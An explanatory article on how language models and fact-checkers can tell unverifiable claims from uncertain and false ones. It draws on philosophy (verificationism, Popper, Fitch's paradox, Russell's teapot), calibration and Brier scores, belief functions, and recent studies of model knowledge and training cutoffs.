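# Teaching language models to tell unverifiable claims from uncertain and false ones

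## What is the difference between an unverifiable claim, an uncertain one and a false one?

A claim is a statement that someone presents as true. Whether it is true, how confident one should be that it is true, and whether anyone can check it are separate questions. A claim is false if it is not true, and uncertain if it deserves middling confidence, where confidence is the probability that a person or program gives to the claim being true. A claim is unverifiable if evidence obtainable by some stated means could not settle it, so using the term fully requires specifying who would check the claim, with what, and when.

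People now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to look up facts and judge other people's claims. A model that confuses the three questions may call a claim false because it found no evidence for it, hedge about a plain fact, or give a confident answer when nobody could know. The seven claims in this table get different answers to the three questions.

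| Claim | Is it true? | How confident should one be? | Can anyone check it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riga is in Latvia | Yes | Close to 1 | Yes, anyone with a map |
| Riga is in Estonia | No | Close to 0 | Yes, anyone with a map |
| A fair coin that someone tosses in public tomorrow will land heads | Open until the toss | 0.5 | Nobody today, any onlooker tomorrow |
| The number of stars in the observable universe is even | Yes or no, and nobody knows which | 0.5 | Nobody, with any existing instrument |
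| Julius Caesar sneezed at least once in 60 BC | Almost certainly yes | Close to 1 | Nobody, with any known record |
| "I had a headache last night" (a user to a chatbot) | The user knows | High, unless there is some reason for doubt | The user, from memory; hardly anyone else |
| The city of Staakess is located in Marbate (both names invented) | False, or neither true nor false | Close to 0 | One can look for the places and find none |

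The Caesar claim is close to certain because of what is known about people in general, even though no known text mentions the sneeze. For *How often do normal persons sneeze and blow the nose?* (2002), 80 hospital employees and medical students kept diaries for 14 days, and more than 95% of them sneezed fewer than four times a day on average. That figure is an upper limit, and the study assumed that everybody sneezes now and then, so the lower limit has to be a guess. Suppose Caesar had a 95% chance of not sneezing on any given day, which is a generous estimate, and that the days were independent. His chance of not sneezing for all 355 days of an ordinary Roman year would be 0.95 to the power of 355, or about one in eighty million.

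The star claim comes from a 2014 *New York Times* interview with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, reproduced in Christian Leaders' *Is Atheism Irrational?* Astronomers estimate the total number of stars from the number and brightness of galaxies, as the European Space Agency's *How many stars are there in the Universe* explains. A rough total doesn't indicate whether the exact number is even, so 0.5 is the right confidence, assuming that one fixes a moment and a definition of "star". The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example that either "the number of coins in my pocket is even" or its denial is a truth he does not know. Before he looks, he should give that claim 0.5 as well, but he can settle it in a few seconds by emptying his pocket.

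### Who could check it, and with what?

By the most generous standard, a claim is checkable in principle if someone can describe an observation that would settle it. Nobody could check whether the far side of the Moon had mountains until a Soviet probe photographed it in 1959, but people already knew what kind of observation it would take. The claim about Caesar's sneeze also meets this standard, because a companion who kept a diary could have settled it. So does the claim about the number of stars, if we allow an observer with unlimited time and a very good telescope.

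A stricter standard requires evidence that exists now, and the Caesar claim does not meet it. An even stricter standard requires evidence that the checker already has. A person with three newspaper articles about Latvian tax law may be unable to settle a question that a fourth article would answer.

Automated fact-checking runs into trouble because the evidence a system has found may not be all the evidence that exists. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2024) describes the usual sequence, in which a system picks out verifiable claims, ranks them by importance, then retrieves evidence and gives a verdict. The first step comes before the search, so nobody yet knows whether evidence exists. Systems therefore tend to ignore the availability of evidence and look only for claims about the real world. The Caesar claim would pass this step. If the search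 then finds nothing, the verdict is "not enough information", which applies only to the evidence retrieved, and a better search might still find more.

The narrowest standard is what one model has stored from its training. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, the source of the Staakess example, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) define three labels relative to that store, K. A statement φ counts as true for the model if P(φ | K), the support K gives it, reaches a threshold, as false if the support for its negation reaches a threshold, and as "neither" if both fall short. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but if the training text never mentioned Bissau, the statement falls outside K and its label for that model is "neither".

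This definition is useful for studying what a model has stored, but its third label, "neither", should not be read as "unverifiable". With thresholds well above one half, a claim about tomorrow's coin toss is labeled "neither", although people will be able to check the result. The claim about Caesar's sneeze can't be verified, yet it is labeled "true" for any model with ordinary information about sneezing.

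### Why do some claims resist checking?

Some evidence has disappeared or never existed, as in the Caesar example. Other evidence does not exist yet. We can check the coin toss tomorrow, but nobody alive today will be able to check a forecast about the year 2200. Evidence can also exist but be secret. A government's archivists could find out this afternoon whether it holds a certain file, but an outsider may never be able to.

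Private experience also leaves one person better placed than everyone else. The user who reports a headache remembers it; a chatbot has only the user's word, which philosophers call testimony. Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga leave claims about personal experience out of the verifiable ones altogether. Preferences and intentions raise the same difficulty. Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *AFaCTA*, a study of how to label factual claims in political speech, give the example of a tweet accusing Democrats and the media of using the coronavirus to scare people. What the accused said is on record, but objective evidence cannot establish what they intended. (One might object that leaked emails sometimes do. That would move the example from private experience to secrecy.)

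Vague wording is a fault in the claim itself, and the speaker can often fix it. Ni and colleagues count a statement as verifiable if it gives enough specific information to guide a fact-checker. By this definition, "MIT is a good university" is harder to verify than a sentence that puts MIT near the top of the QS ranking, because the second sentence includes a source to check. In practice, it is hard to decide which statements are verifiable. When two experts independently labelled sentences from governors' speeches, their Cohen's kappa was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For tweets about COVID-19, it was 0.58. Most disagreements were over sentences that could be read as either a checkable assertion or an expression of feeling.

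Value judgements often appear in the same sentence as checkable facts. One governor spoke of "needed projects" in Alabama, such as widening a highway to six lanes. Anyone can check whether the state is widening the road, but whether Alabama needed it depends partly on what one wants from a road budget, and no measurement can settle that part.

Lastly, a claim may be about something that does not exist. Some philosophers count "Staakess is located in Marbate" as false because it implies that such a city exists, while others hold that it has no truth value. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is correct within a well-known cartoon, but Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, class it as neither true nor false because they are asking about the real world. A model's training text probably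 mentions Bikini Bottom many times but never mentions Staakess.

Ni and colleagues treat check-worthiness, the fact-checkers' term for whether a claim matters, as a separate dimension. In one dataset they examined, annotators had marked the coronavirus accusation, which was unverifiable, as worth checking, and a verifiable tweet reporting that Italy's prime minister had announced a national lockdown as not worth checking.

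### How does a language model come by its facts?

A language model encodes facts in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts so that the model predicts text well, and has no list of facts to consult. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews earlier research that locates factual associations mainly in the MLP layers, the parts of the network that process each word position separately. But each fact does not seem to be stored in just one place. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) cites evidence that different subsets of parameters can encode the same knowledge, and that a model may answer one phrasing of a question correctly and a paraphrase wrongly.

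A model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the missing name. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions, two of which reversed the fact, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played their first gig. The strongest models had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they didn't write out some reasoning first. This hardly matters for a claim like "Riga is in Latvia", but for an obscure claim, a model's failure to answer is weak evidence that its training text lacked the answer.

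A model's training cutoff is the date of the most recent text it was trained on. Not all developers use the term in exactly this way. Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguishes the training data cutoff, which is July 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, from an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", February 2025, up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. Many developers publish no date. *JFinBench* (2026), a Japanese finance benchmark, lists nine recent models without one, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4.

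Outsiders can estimate when a model's knowledge ends by asking it about events month by month. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this with financial news in *FinCutBench*, looking for the month in which a model's accuracy settled at a low level. That month was June 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 with an official cutoff of 30 April. It was also June for GPT-5.6 Sol, four months after the official cutoff, though resampling the questions gave estimates from March to June.

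Models can make the opposite error. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ended in September 2023, well before its declared cutoff, while the model gave its cutoff as September 2021. It declined to answer only 32.2% of questions about later events. A model can also treat the absence of an event from its training text as evidence that the event didn't happen, as some chatbots did in January 2026 when they denied that the United States had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

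Web retrieval is the usual remedy. A search tool finds pages and adds their text to the model's input, so the model can draw on that text as well as on what it learned in training. The tool is separate from the model and may not be available. Anthropic's *Models overview* notes that an organisation's administrator can switch web search off. Retrieval makes the result of yesterday's coin toss available, but it can't settle the claims about the stars or Caesar, though it may confirm that nobody has the evidence.

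### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often claims given that confidence turn out to be true. If a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to each of a large number of claims and about 80% of them are true, it is well calibrated at that level. A single claim cannot show whether a model is well calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated one may be wrong about a claim it gave 0.8.

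The Brier score for a claim is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better. If a model gives ten claims a probability of 0.8 each and eight are true, each true claim scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each false one scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The average is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. If the model had given all ten a probability of 1, the true claims would have scored 0 and the false ones 1, for a worse average of 0.20.

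Answering 0.5 every time scores exactly 0.25, whatever the outcomes. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports scores for small models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using as confidence the probability that a model put on "True" when it judged its own answer. With the default prompt, Phi-2 scored 0.204, which is better than always answering 0.5, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B scored 0.370, which is worse. On fair coin tosses, 0.25 is the best score anyone can expect. A 0.5 on a claim about the number of stars can't be scored, because there is no outcome to compare it with.

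### What should a model do with each kind of claim?

A model should correct a false claim. If a user writes that Riga is in Estonia, the useful reply is that Riga is in Latvia, with no discussion of the limits of knowledge.

An uncertain claim calls for more searching, provided there is something to find. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) recommends using a model's stated confidence to decide when to check outside sources, not as evidence that a claim is true. The models in that study could give useful confidence figures without special training, but asking the same model repeatedly sometimes reproduced a shared error with high confidence. This approach also fails if a model is more confident when it is wrong. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) found that models from four open families reported more confidence in invented facts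 than in correct ones. When a correct answer was compared with a fabricated one, the correct answer had the higher confidence only 28–36% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A system that searches only when such a model expresses doubt would skip many of the answers that most need checking.

When a claim is unverifiable, the model should say so and specify by what means it can't be verified. It can usually also say how confident it is. Caesar almost certainly sneezed in 60 BC, though no known record shows it. The number of stars is as likely to be odd as even, and further searching is a waste of time. If a user reports a headache, demanding proof would be absurd, and a chatbot can normally take the user's word and help. If a user asks about Staakess, the chatbot can say that it finds no such place and ask where the user came across the name.

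A bare "I don't know" does not tell the user which of these situations applies. Anthropic (2026), on its Transparency Hub, says that honesty includes admitting when the model lacks an answer instead of guessing. It tests this with factual questions on 41 subjects and marks each reply as right, wrong or declined. Those questions have known answers, so "I don't know" points to a gap in the model's knowledge. Researchers call this model uncertainty, as opposed to data uncertainty, where the question has no single answer. Outside such a test, users need to know whether anyone has the answer to decide whether to keep looking.

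## Why can truth, confidence and checkability not be reduced to one another?

There are two tempting ways to reduce truth, confidence and checkability to two questions. The older proposal, which a philosopher might make, is that a claim nobody could check is neither true nor false, which makes checkability part of truth. A forecaster might say that a probability captures everything worth knowing about an unsettled claim, so "unverifiable" just means "about 0.5".

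### Verificationism

The logical positivists, a movement centred on Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s and 1930s, tied the meaning of a statement to observation. A. J. Ayer brought the idea to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). The University of Notre Dame's course notes *Verificationism* (2011) follow his argument that a statement about something beyond all possible experience is nonsense, so the question of its truth does not arise. Nobody can think of an observation that would count for or against one of his examples, "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress".

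Ayer required only that a claim be verifiable in principle, and his own example was the mountains on the far side of the Moon. The claims about Caesar's sneeze and the number of stars also meet that standard, so they are meaningful by his principle. The positivists disagreed about what "in principle" allows. According to *Verificationism and (Some of) its Discontents* (Uebel, 2019), Moritz Schlick required only that a check be logically conceivable, and he counted claims about one's own life after death as verifiable by waiting. Rudolf Carnap required that the laws of nature permit the check.

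Denying a truth value to the claim about the stars therefore requires a stricter principle than Ayer's, and even his had serious problems. In its strong form, the principle makes a statement meaningful only if some set of observations would logically guarantee it. That excludes "arsenic is poisonous", since no finite number of poisonings guarantees a general law. Requiring instead that observations could refute the statement excludes "there is at least one red swan", because however many white swans we observe, a red one could exist elsewhere. Accepting statements that observations could either prove or refute still excludes "every question has an answer". Verifying it would require going through every question, and refuting it would require going through every possible answer to some question. Claims about electrons do not follow from observations either, although the positivists regarded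 physics as a model of meaningful talk.

Ayer preferred a weak form of the verification principle, which requires only that some observation be relevant to a statement. Under his 1936 definition, a statement is meaningful if, together with some other premises, it entails an observation statement that those premises do not entail alone. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that any statement meets this condition. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" and the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, this is red" together entail "this is red", which the premise alone does not entail.

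In 1946 Ayer restricted the extra premises that can be used to verify a statement. A statement is directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if it yields a new observation statement when combined with other observation statements. It is indirectly verifiable if it yields a new observation statement when combined with premises that are each directly verifiable, true by definition, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable. The logician Alonzo Church replied with a construction that again makes every sentence count as verifiable. Let p, q and r be observation statements, none of which entails another, and let s be any sentence. Let C be the sentence "(not-p and q) or (r and not-s)".

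1. C and p together entail r, which p alone does not. So C is directly verifiable and can serve as a premise.
2. C and s together entail q. If C alone does not entail q, then s is indirectly verifiable.
3. If C alone does entail q, then "r and not-s" must entail it too. So not-s yields q when combined with r, which r alone does not, and not-s is directly verifiable.

For any sentence s, either s or its denial meets Ayer's definition, and if a denial is meaningful, so is the sentence it denies. Every sentence would therefore count as meaningful. This refutes Ayer's definition but doesn't rule out every other definition. Uebel lists several later attempts, including Crispin Wright's 1993 amendment of Ayer's definition, and considers the discussion still open.

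The best-known objection is that the principle fails its own test. "Only verifiable statements and truths by definition are meaningful" doesn't report an observation, and it doesn't look like a truth by definition. Ayer answered that it was a definition, though not an arbitrary one, which leaves open why anyone should adopt it. Uebel reads Carnap as treating it as a proposal for how to build a language for science, which is neither true nor false. In *Testability and Meaning*, Carnap calls the choice between stricter and looser requirements "a matter of practical decision". Surovell, in *Carnap's Response to the Charge that Verificationism is Self-Undermining*, instead reads him as giving a definition of "meaningful" that satisfies its own standard.

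Both readings keep the principle coherent, but a decision about which sentences to admit into science can't make the number of stars neither even nor odd. Carnap seems to have made a similar distinction. Uebel reports that from 1935, under the influence of the logician Alfred Tarski, Carnap treated truth and verification as different concepts.

### Falsifiability

In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper proposed that a system of statements belongs to empirical science only if experience could refute it. This criterion admits "It will rain here tomorrow" but excludes "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow." Popper objected to being grouped with the positivists, as he often is, and called it a myth that he had ever meant the criterion as a test of meaning: "It draws a line inside meaningful language, not around it."

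The sentence "It will rain or it will not rain" is unfalsifiable and certainly true. "There is at least one red swan" is also unfalsifiable, but seeing one red swan would verify it. So "unfalsifiable" means neither "false" nor "unverifiable". Popper also accepted that untestable ideas can help science, and gave early speculation about atoms as an example.

Popper admitted that a determined person can protect any theory from refutation by adding an assumption or changing a definition. He responded by making it a rule of scientific method not to do this. Whether a claim is open to refutation then depends partly on how its defenders behave.

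### If every truth can be known, is every truth known?

A more modest position than Ayer's is that every truth is something somebody could know. Philosophers call such views anti-realist, and Michael Dummett is their best-known defender. In 1963 Frederic Fitch published a short proof that seems to refute them. An anonymous referee had sent it to him in 1945, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) identifies the referee as Church. In the proof, "somebody knows" covers anyone at any time.

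1. Suppose that every truth can be known.
2. Suppose also that there is a truth, p, that nobody ever knows. Then the sentence "p, and nobody ever knows that p" is true.
3. By step 1, somebody could know that whole sentence.
4. A person who knows an "and" sentence knows both halves. So this person would know p, and would also know that nobody ever knows p.
5. People can only know what is true. So it would be true that nobody ever knows p.
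6. But by step 4 this person knows p, which is a contradiction. Nobody could know the sentence after all.
7. So steps 1 and 2 can't both be right. If every truth can be known, then there is no truth that nobody ever knows.

Suppose nobody ever learns whether the number of stars is even. Then we can be sure that either "the number is even, and nobody ever knows that it is" or "the number is odd, and nobody ever knows that it is" is true. But nobody can know which, because finding out would make both false.

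Timothy Williamson suggested that anti-realists could respond by adopting intuitionistic logic, which does not allow the step from "it is not the case that not-A" to "A". The proof then shows only that, if p is true, it is not the case that nobody ever knows p. But this still implies that if nobody ever knows p, then p is false. So if nobody ever knows whether the number of stars is even, it follows both that the number isn't even and that it is not the case that it isn't even. To avoid this contradiction, the anti-realist has to deny that any claim stays undecided for ever, while still saying that not all claims get decided. Dummett was among the few who found this acceptable. It may suit mathematics, where one can argue that truth depends on proof, but it is hard to see why a fact about stars should depend on whether anyone finds it out.

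In his other reply, from 2001, Dummett limited the principle to basic statements, the simple ones from which we build others with words like "and" and "not". The truth of a compound statement then follows from its parts. Fitch's sentence is compound, so step 3 fails. Neil Tennant excluded only statements that nobody could know without contradiction, and he calls the rest Cartesian. He objects that Dummett's version leaves out many compound statements that people can obviously know.

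Critics say the only reason for these restrictions is to block the proof. Williamson also tried to revive the paradox with a sentence he took to be Cartesian. Suppose there is a piece of Roman pottery at a certain spot and nobody ever finds out. His sentence is "there is pottery there, and if anyone ever knows it, n is even", where n is the actual number of books on his desk. The sentence is true because nobody ever knows about the pottery. If someone could know the sentence, that person would know about the pottery, and n would have to be even. The same sentence with "odd" would show that n has to be odd. Tennant answered that if n is 13, knowing the "even" version would require 13 to be even, so that version was never Cartesian. Williamson and Tennant were still arguing about this in 2010.

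Dorothy Edgington proposed that a truth about our world need only be knowable from some possible situation, not necessarily ours. This resembles the idea that a companion with a diary could have recorded Caesar's sneeze. Williamson objects that the knower in the other situation would need to think about our history in particular, and nothing connects that person to it.

No contradiction follows from supposing that someone knows the number of stars is even, so Tennant's principle implies that if the number is even, somebody could know it. A realist may disagree. But "could" is a very weak requirement here, and whichever side is right, a fact-checker with a few databases and a deadline will meet truths she can't settle.

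### Can one probability do all the work?

Tomorrow's coin toss and the claim about the stars both get a probability of 0.5 today, which gives each an expected Brier score of 0.25. After the toss, someone who sees the result can change their probability to 0 or 1 and score 0. No existing instrument can help with the claim about the stars, so its expected score stays at 0.25. The probability is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't show which claim can be checked.

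This suggests a definition. Suppose a person gives a claim a probability p. If p is well judged, the claim is true with probability p and scores (1 − p)², and false with probability 1 − p and scores p². The expected score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

After an inquiry, the probability has a new value q, which depends on the result. The claim's checkability, relative to that inquiry, is the expected reduction in the score, which is p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q). This equals the average of (q − p)², so a claim is more checkable the more we should expect the inquiry to change our probability.

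The table applies the definition to some familiar claims. It assumes that the map and the diary are never wrong, and it adds a witness who reports the coin correctly 80% of the time.

| Claim | Inquiry | Expected score before | Expected score after | Reduction | Share removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The coin lands heads | Look at it tomorrow | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |
| The coin lands heads | Ask the witness | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 36% |
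| The number of stars is even | Any existing telescope | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| Riga is in Latvia (p = 0.999) | Look at a map | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 100% |
| Caesar sneezed in 60 BC | Search all known records | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 | 0 | 0% |
| Caesar sneezed in 60 BC | Read a complete diary, if one turned up | 0.00000001 | 0 | 0.00000001 | 100% |

The definition fails for claims that are already almost certain. Caesar's sneeze has a checkability of practically zero even if someone finds the diary, because we are already almost certain that he sneezed. By the same measure, "Riga is in Latvia" is 250 times less checkable than the coin toss, although anyone with a map can check it. The definition measures whether an inquiry is worth the trouble, which is useful but different from whether the inquiry would settle the claim.

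Dividing the reduction by the original score, as in the last column, mostly fixes this problem. Riga and the coin get 100%, the stars get 0%, and Caesar gets 0% or 100% depending on whether there is a diary. The share is undefined when p is exactly 0 or 1. It is also undefined for claims without a truth value, which include "Staakess is located in Marbate" if one thinks that sentence is neither true nor false.

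A worse problem is that the expected improvement is calculated from the same belief that may be wrong. If a model gives "Riga is in Estonia" a probability of 0.99, the expected improvement in its score from looking at a map is at most 0.0099. The claim is false, so the actual improvement would be about 0.98. A program that used the expected improvement to decide what to look up would skip its most confident mistakes.

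### Three values and four

Another approach is to use several labels instead of a single number. In the 1950s the logician Stephen Kleene set out a logic with three values: true, false and undefined. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) quotes his description of the third value as "an absence of information". In strong Kleene logic, an "or" sentence is true if either part is true, and an "and" sentence is false if either part is false, even when the other part is undefined. In weak Kleene logic, one undefined part makes the whole sentence undefined.

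Both versions mishandle the claim that the number of stars is even. If "the number is even" is undefined, so is "the number is not even", and so is "the number is even or it is not", even though that last claim is certain. Probability avoids this problem by giving each half 0.5 and the whole 1. The third value also fails to distinguish one coin landing heads, which has a probability of 0.5, from ten coins all landing heads, which has a probability of about 0.001.

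Nuel Belnap's four values, from 1977, describe what a computer has been told about a claim: that it is true, that it is false, both, or neither. If one archive says a minister was born in 1950 and another gives a different year, the computer has been told both that she was born in 1950 and that she wasn't. In classical logic, any claim follows from a contradiction. "She was born in 1950" implies "she was born in 1950 or the Moon is made of cheese", and adding "she was not born in 1950" then proves that the Moon is made of cheese. Belnap's logic blocks that last step, so a contradiction about one minister can't be used to prove unrelated claims. "Both" and "neither" describe the computer's information, not the minister herself, who has only one year of birth.

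Allen and colleagues built a system of this kind with a language model as the source of information, described in a 2025 paper and its extended version. They ask the model whether it can verify a claim and, separately, whether it can refute it. They repeat each question several times and take the majority answer. The system labels the claim "true" if the answers are yes to verifying and no to refuting, and "false" if they are the reverse. If the answers are yes to both questions or no to both, the system abstains.

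They tested this on 800 question-and-answer pairs, half from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and half from SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones. Half of the answers in each set were right. They used six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. On SimpleQA, the three larger models reached a macro F1 of 0.736, against 0.657 when the researchers just asked for "true" or "false". Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each label and averages over the labels; 1 is perfect. But the system gave a verdict on only 58% of the pairs, while the simpler method had to answer all of them, so part of the gain may come from skipping hard cases. A fairer comparison would let the simpler method skip the 42% it is least confident about.

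The abstentions are more interesting for the present question. On SimpleQA the larger models claimed to be able both to verify and to refute 31% of the pairs, and to do neither for 11%. Every pair had a known right answer, so none of these labels marked an unverifiable claim. They also varied with the model. With one style of prompt, the GPT models said "both" for 59% of the SimpleQA pairs and "neither" for about 0.1%. For the Claude models, the figures were 20% and 30%. A label that changes this much between models is telling us about the models. (Whether models have an internal "neither" state, which researchers look for with probes, is a separate matter.)

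One of their examples got "neither" for another reason. The model neither verified nor refuted the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it. More evidence about ships would not help much, because the speaker has to say what counts as a discovery.

The "both" label did help find errors. The researchers ran the system on a set of rules and statements about medicines, which implied another 712 statements. The system flagged 92 contradictions, such as the conclusions that opioids are not addictive and that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma, and could still reason about the rest.

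### Belief functions

Four labels can't express degrees of belief. Arthur Dempster in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976) developed a method that can, and that also allows for missing evidence. A person divides one unit of belief, called mass, among "true", "false" and "true or false". The last holds whatever mass the evidence doesn't assign to either of the first two.

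Suppose a newspaper reports that a minister has resigned, and we think there is a 70% chance that the paper is reliable on such things. If it isn't, its report gives us no evidence either way. So we assign a mass of 0.7 to "true" and none to "false", and leave 0.3 unassigned. The belief in the resignation is then 0.7, and its plausibility, which is 1 minus the mass on "false", is 1. With a single probability, we would have to divide the remaining 0.3 between "true" and "false".

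Now an independent source, which we trust at 60%, denies the report. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses:

- Only the newspaper is reliable: 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, which goes to "true".
- Only the other source is reliable: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which goes to "false".
- Neither is reliable: 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which stays unassigned.
- Both are reliable: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which is impossible, since they contradict each other.

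The rule discards the impossible 0.42 and divides the rest by 0.58. That leaves about 0.48 on "true", 0.31 on "false" and 0.21 unassigned, so "true" has a belief of 0.48 and a plausibility of 0.69.

Throwing away the conflict can give strange results. In Lotfi Zadeh's example, one doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour, and another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, so the rule makes it certain.

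Unassigned mass measures how little evidence a person has now, not how much more they could get, so it doesn't measure how unverifiable a claim is. For the coin, we have good reason to put 0.5 on each side and leave nothing unassigned. We have good reason to do the same for the stars, since a rough total favours neither answer. The two claims then get the same masses, although only the coin can be checked. Conversely, someone who has never heard of Riga might leave all the mass unassigned for "Riga is in Latvia", which they could quickly check on a map.

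### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or from the question itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. These roughly match data uncertainty and model uncertainty. Tomorrow's coin toss is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, and the number of coins in someone's pocket is an example of epistemic uncertainty.

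For language models, the aleatoric part often comes from ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which doesn't say which championship. A common way to measure this part is to have a model write several clarified versions of a question and answer each one. The average entropy (spread) of the answers to each version is then subtracted from the entropy of all the answers together.

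The question "When did *The Office* end?" could mean the British series or the American one. If both readings are equally likely and the model answers 2003 for one and 2013 for the other, the measure is 1 bit. If the model knows only the American series and answers 2013 both times, the measure is 0, even though the question is still ambiguous. A clear question can also look ambiguous if the model gives different answers to two wordings of it.

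Nahum and colleagues therefore leave out the answers and measure how many distinct readings of a question the model finds. Across three test sets, their best method scored an ambiguous question higher than an unambiguous one about 63% of the time, compared with 61% for the best method that used answers and 50% for guessing. Their method also needs much less computation, but neither method separates ambiguous from unambiguous questions well.

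Even a perfect split would not identify the unverifiable claims, because both kinds of uncertainty occur with and without a way to check.

| | Someone can check | Nobody can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aleatoric | A coin that someone will toss in public tomorrow | A coin that a machine will toss in a sealed box and melt before anyone looks |
| Epistemic | Whether the number of coins in a pocket is even | Whether the number of stars is even |

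The row can also change while the confidence stays the same. Once tomorrow's coin has landed under a cup, the outcome is fixed and the remaining uncertainty is only ignorance, but anyone who hasn't looked should still say 0.5. They can find out by lifting the cup. If the machine has already melted its coin, the uncertainty is also epistemic, but there is no coin left to check.

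## When is a lack of evidence a reason to call a claim false?

A lack of evidence is a reason to call a claim false when we would expect to find evidence if the claim were true. No known record mentions Julius Caesar conquering India in 60 BC, which is an excellent reason to think that he never did, because a conquest on that scale would have left traces in many texts. No known record mentions him sneezing that year either, but this is no reason to think that he didn't, because nobody would have written it down.

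### How much does silence count?

The philosopher Elliott Sober (2009), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, compares the probability of finding no evidence if a claim is true with the probability of finding none if it is false. Finding no evidence counts against the claim only to the extent that this result is less probable if the claim is true than if it is false.

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. Let H be the claim and S the silence, meaning that someone looked for support and found none. Then

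P(H | S) / P(not-H | S) = [P(S | H) / P(S | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)].

The last fraction is the odds on the claim before the search, and the left-hand side is the odds afterwards. The middle fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which finding no evidence changes the odds.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that US forces have captured the president of Venezuela. The model has no web access, and its training text ends in September 2024. Before considering whether that text mentions the capture, the model gives the claim a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, since users are often right but also pass on rumours.

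If the user dates the capture to January 2020 and it did happen, the training text should contain thousands of articles about it. The chance that the model would recall none of them might be 0.001. If the capture didn't happen, the model would almost certainly recall no report of it. The odds that it happened become (0.001 / 1) × (1 / 4), or 1 to 4,000, so the model can safely call the claim false.

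If the user dates the capture to January 2026, the model would recall no report of it whether or not the capture happened. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds remain 1 to 4 and the probability is still 20%.

Sober uses a similar example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone nets fifty fish from a lake, and all of them are more than ten inches long. This would suggest that the lake has few small fish, unless the holes in the net are so large that small fish always escape. A training cutoff similarly excludes every later event, so the absence of such an event from the training data doesn't suggest that it didn't happen.

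Sober's main example is fossils. A fossil of an intermediate form between two species is strong evidence that they share an ancestor, but failing to find one is only weak evidence against it, because few animals fossilise and people have dug up few of those. Suppose a dig has a 1% chance of turning up such a fossil if the species share an ancestor and no chance if they don't. Someone who starts at 50% should move to 100% if the dig finds one and to 49.7% if it doesn't. The probability has to drop in the second case because the starting 50% is an average of the two possible results, weighted by how likely each is. So finding no evidence always lowers a claim's probability if the search could have raised it, but the drop may be far too small to matter.

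Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that scientists who study the distant past do appeal to missing finds, although they seldom had much hope of finding anything. This is a problem for the view that silence counts only when evidence was highly expected. Sober's analysis requires only that evidence be more likely if the claim is true, and weak silences can add up. If each of twenty independent digs had a 20% chance of success, the chance of all twenty failing would be 0.8 to the power of 20, or about 1%. (Twenty searches of the same database are not independent, and may be worth little more than one.)

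Brewer's own proposal is that a missing find is useful because it prompts scientists to investigate other assumptions connected with the claim, such as whether remains could have survived in that kind of rock. One can accept this advice and still use probabilities. A fact-checker who finds nothing should ask why, because the cause may be a cutoff, a paywall or a badly worded query.

### Russell's teapot and the burden of proof

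In a 1952 essay, *Is There a God?*, Bertrand Russell imagined a claim that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to see, orbits the Sun between the Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove the claim, but Russell thought it would be nonsense to treat that as a reason to believe it. He was answering people who wanted sceptics to disprove religious dogmas.

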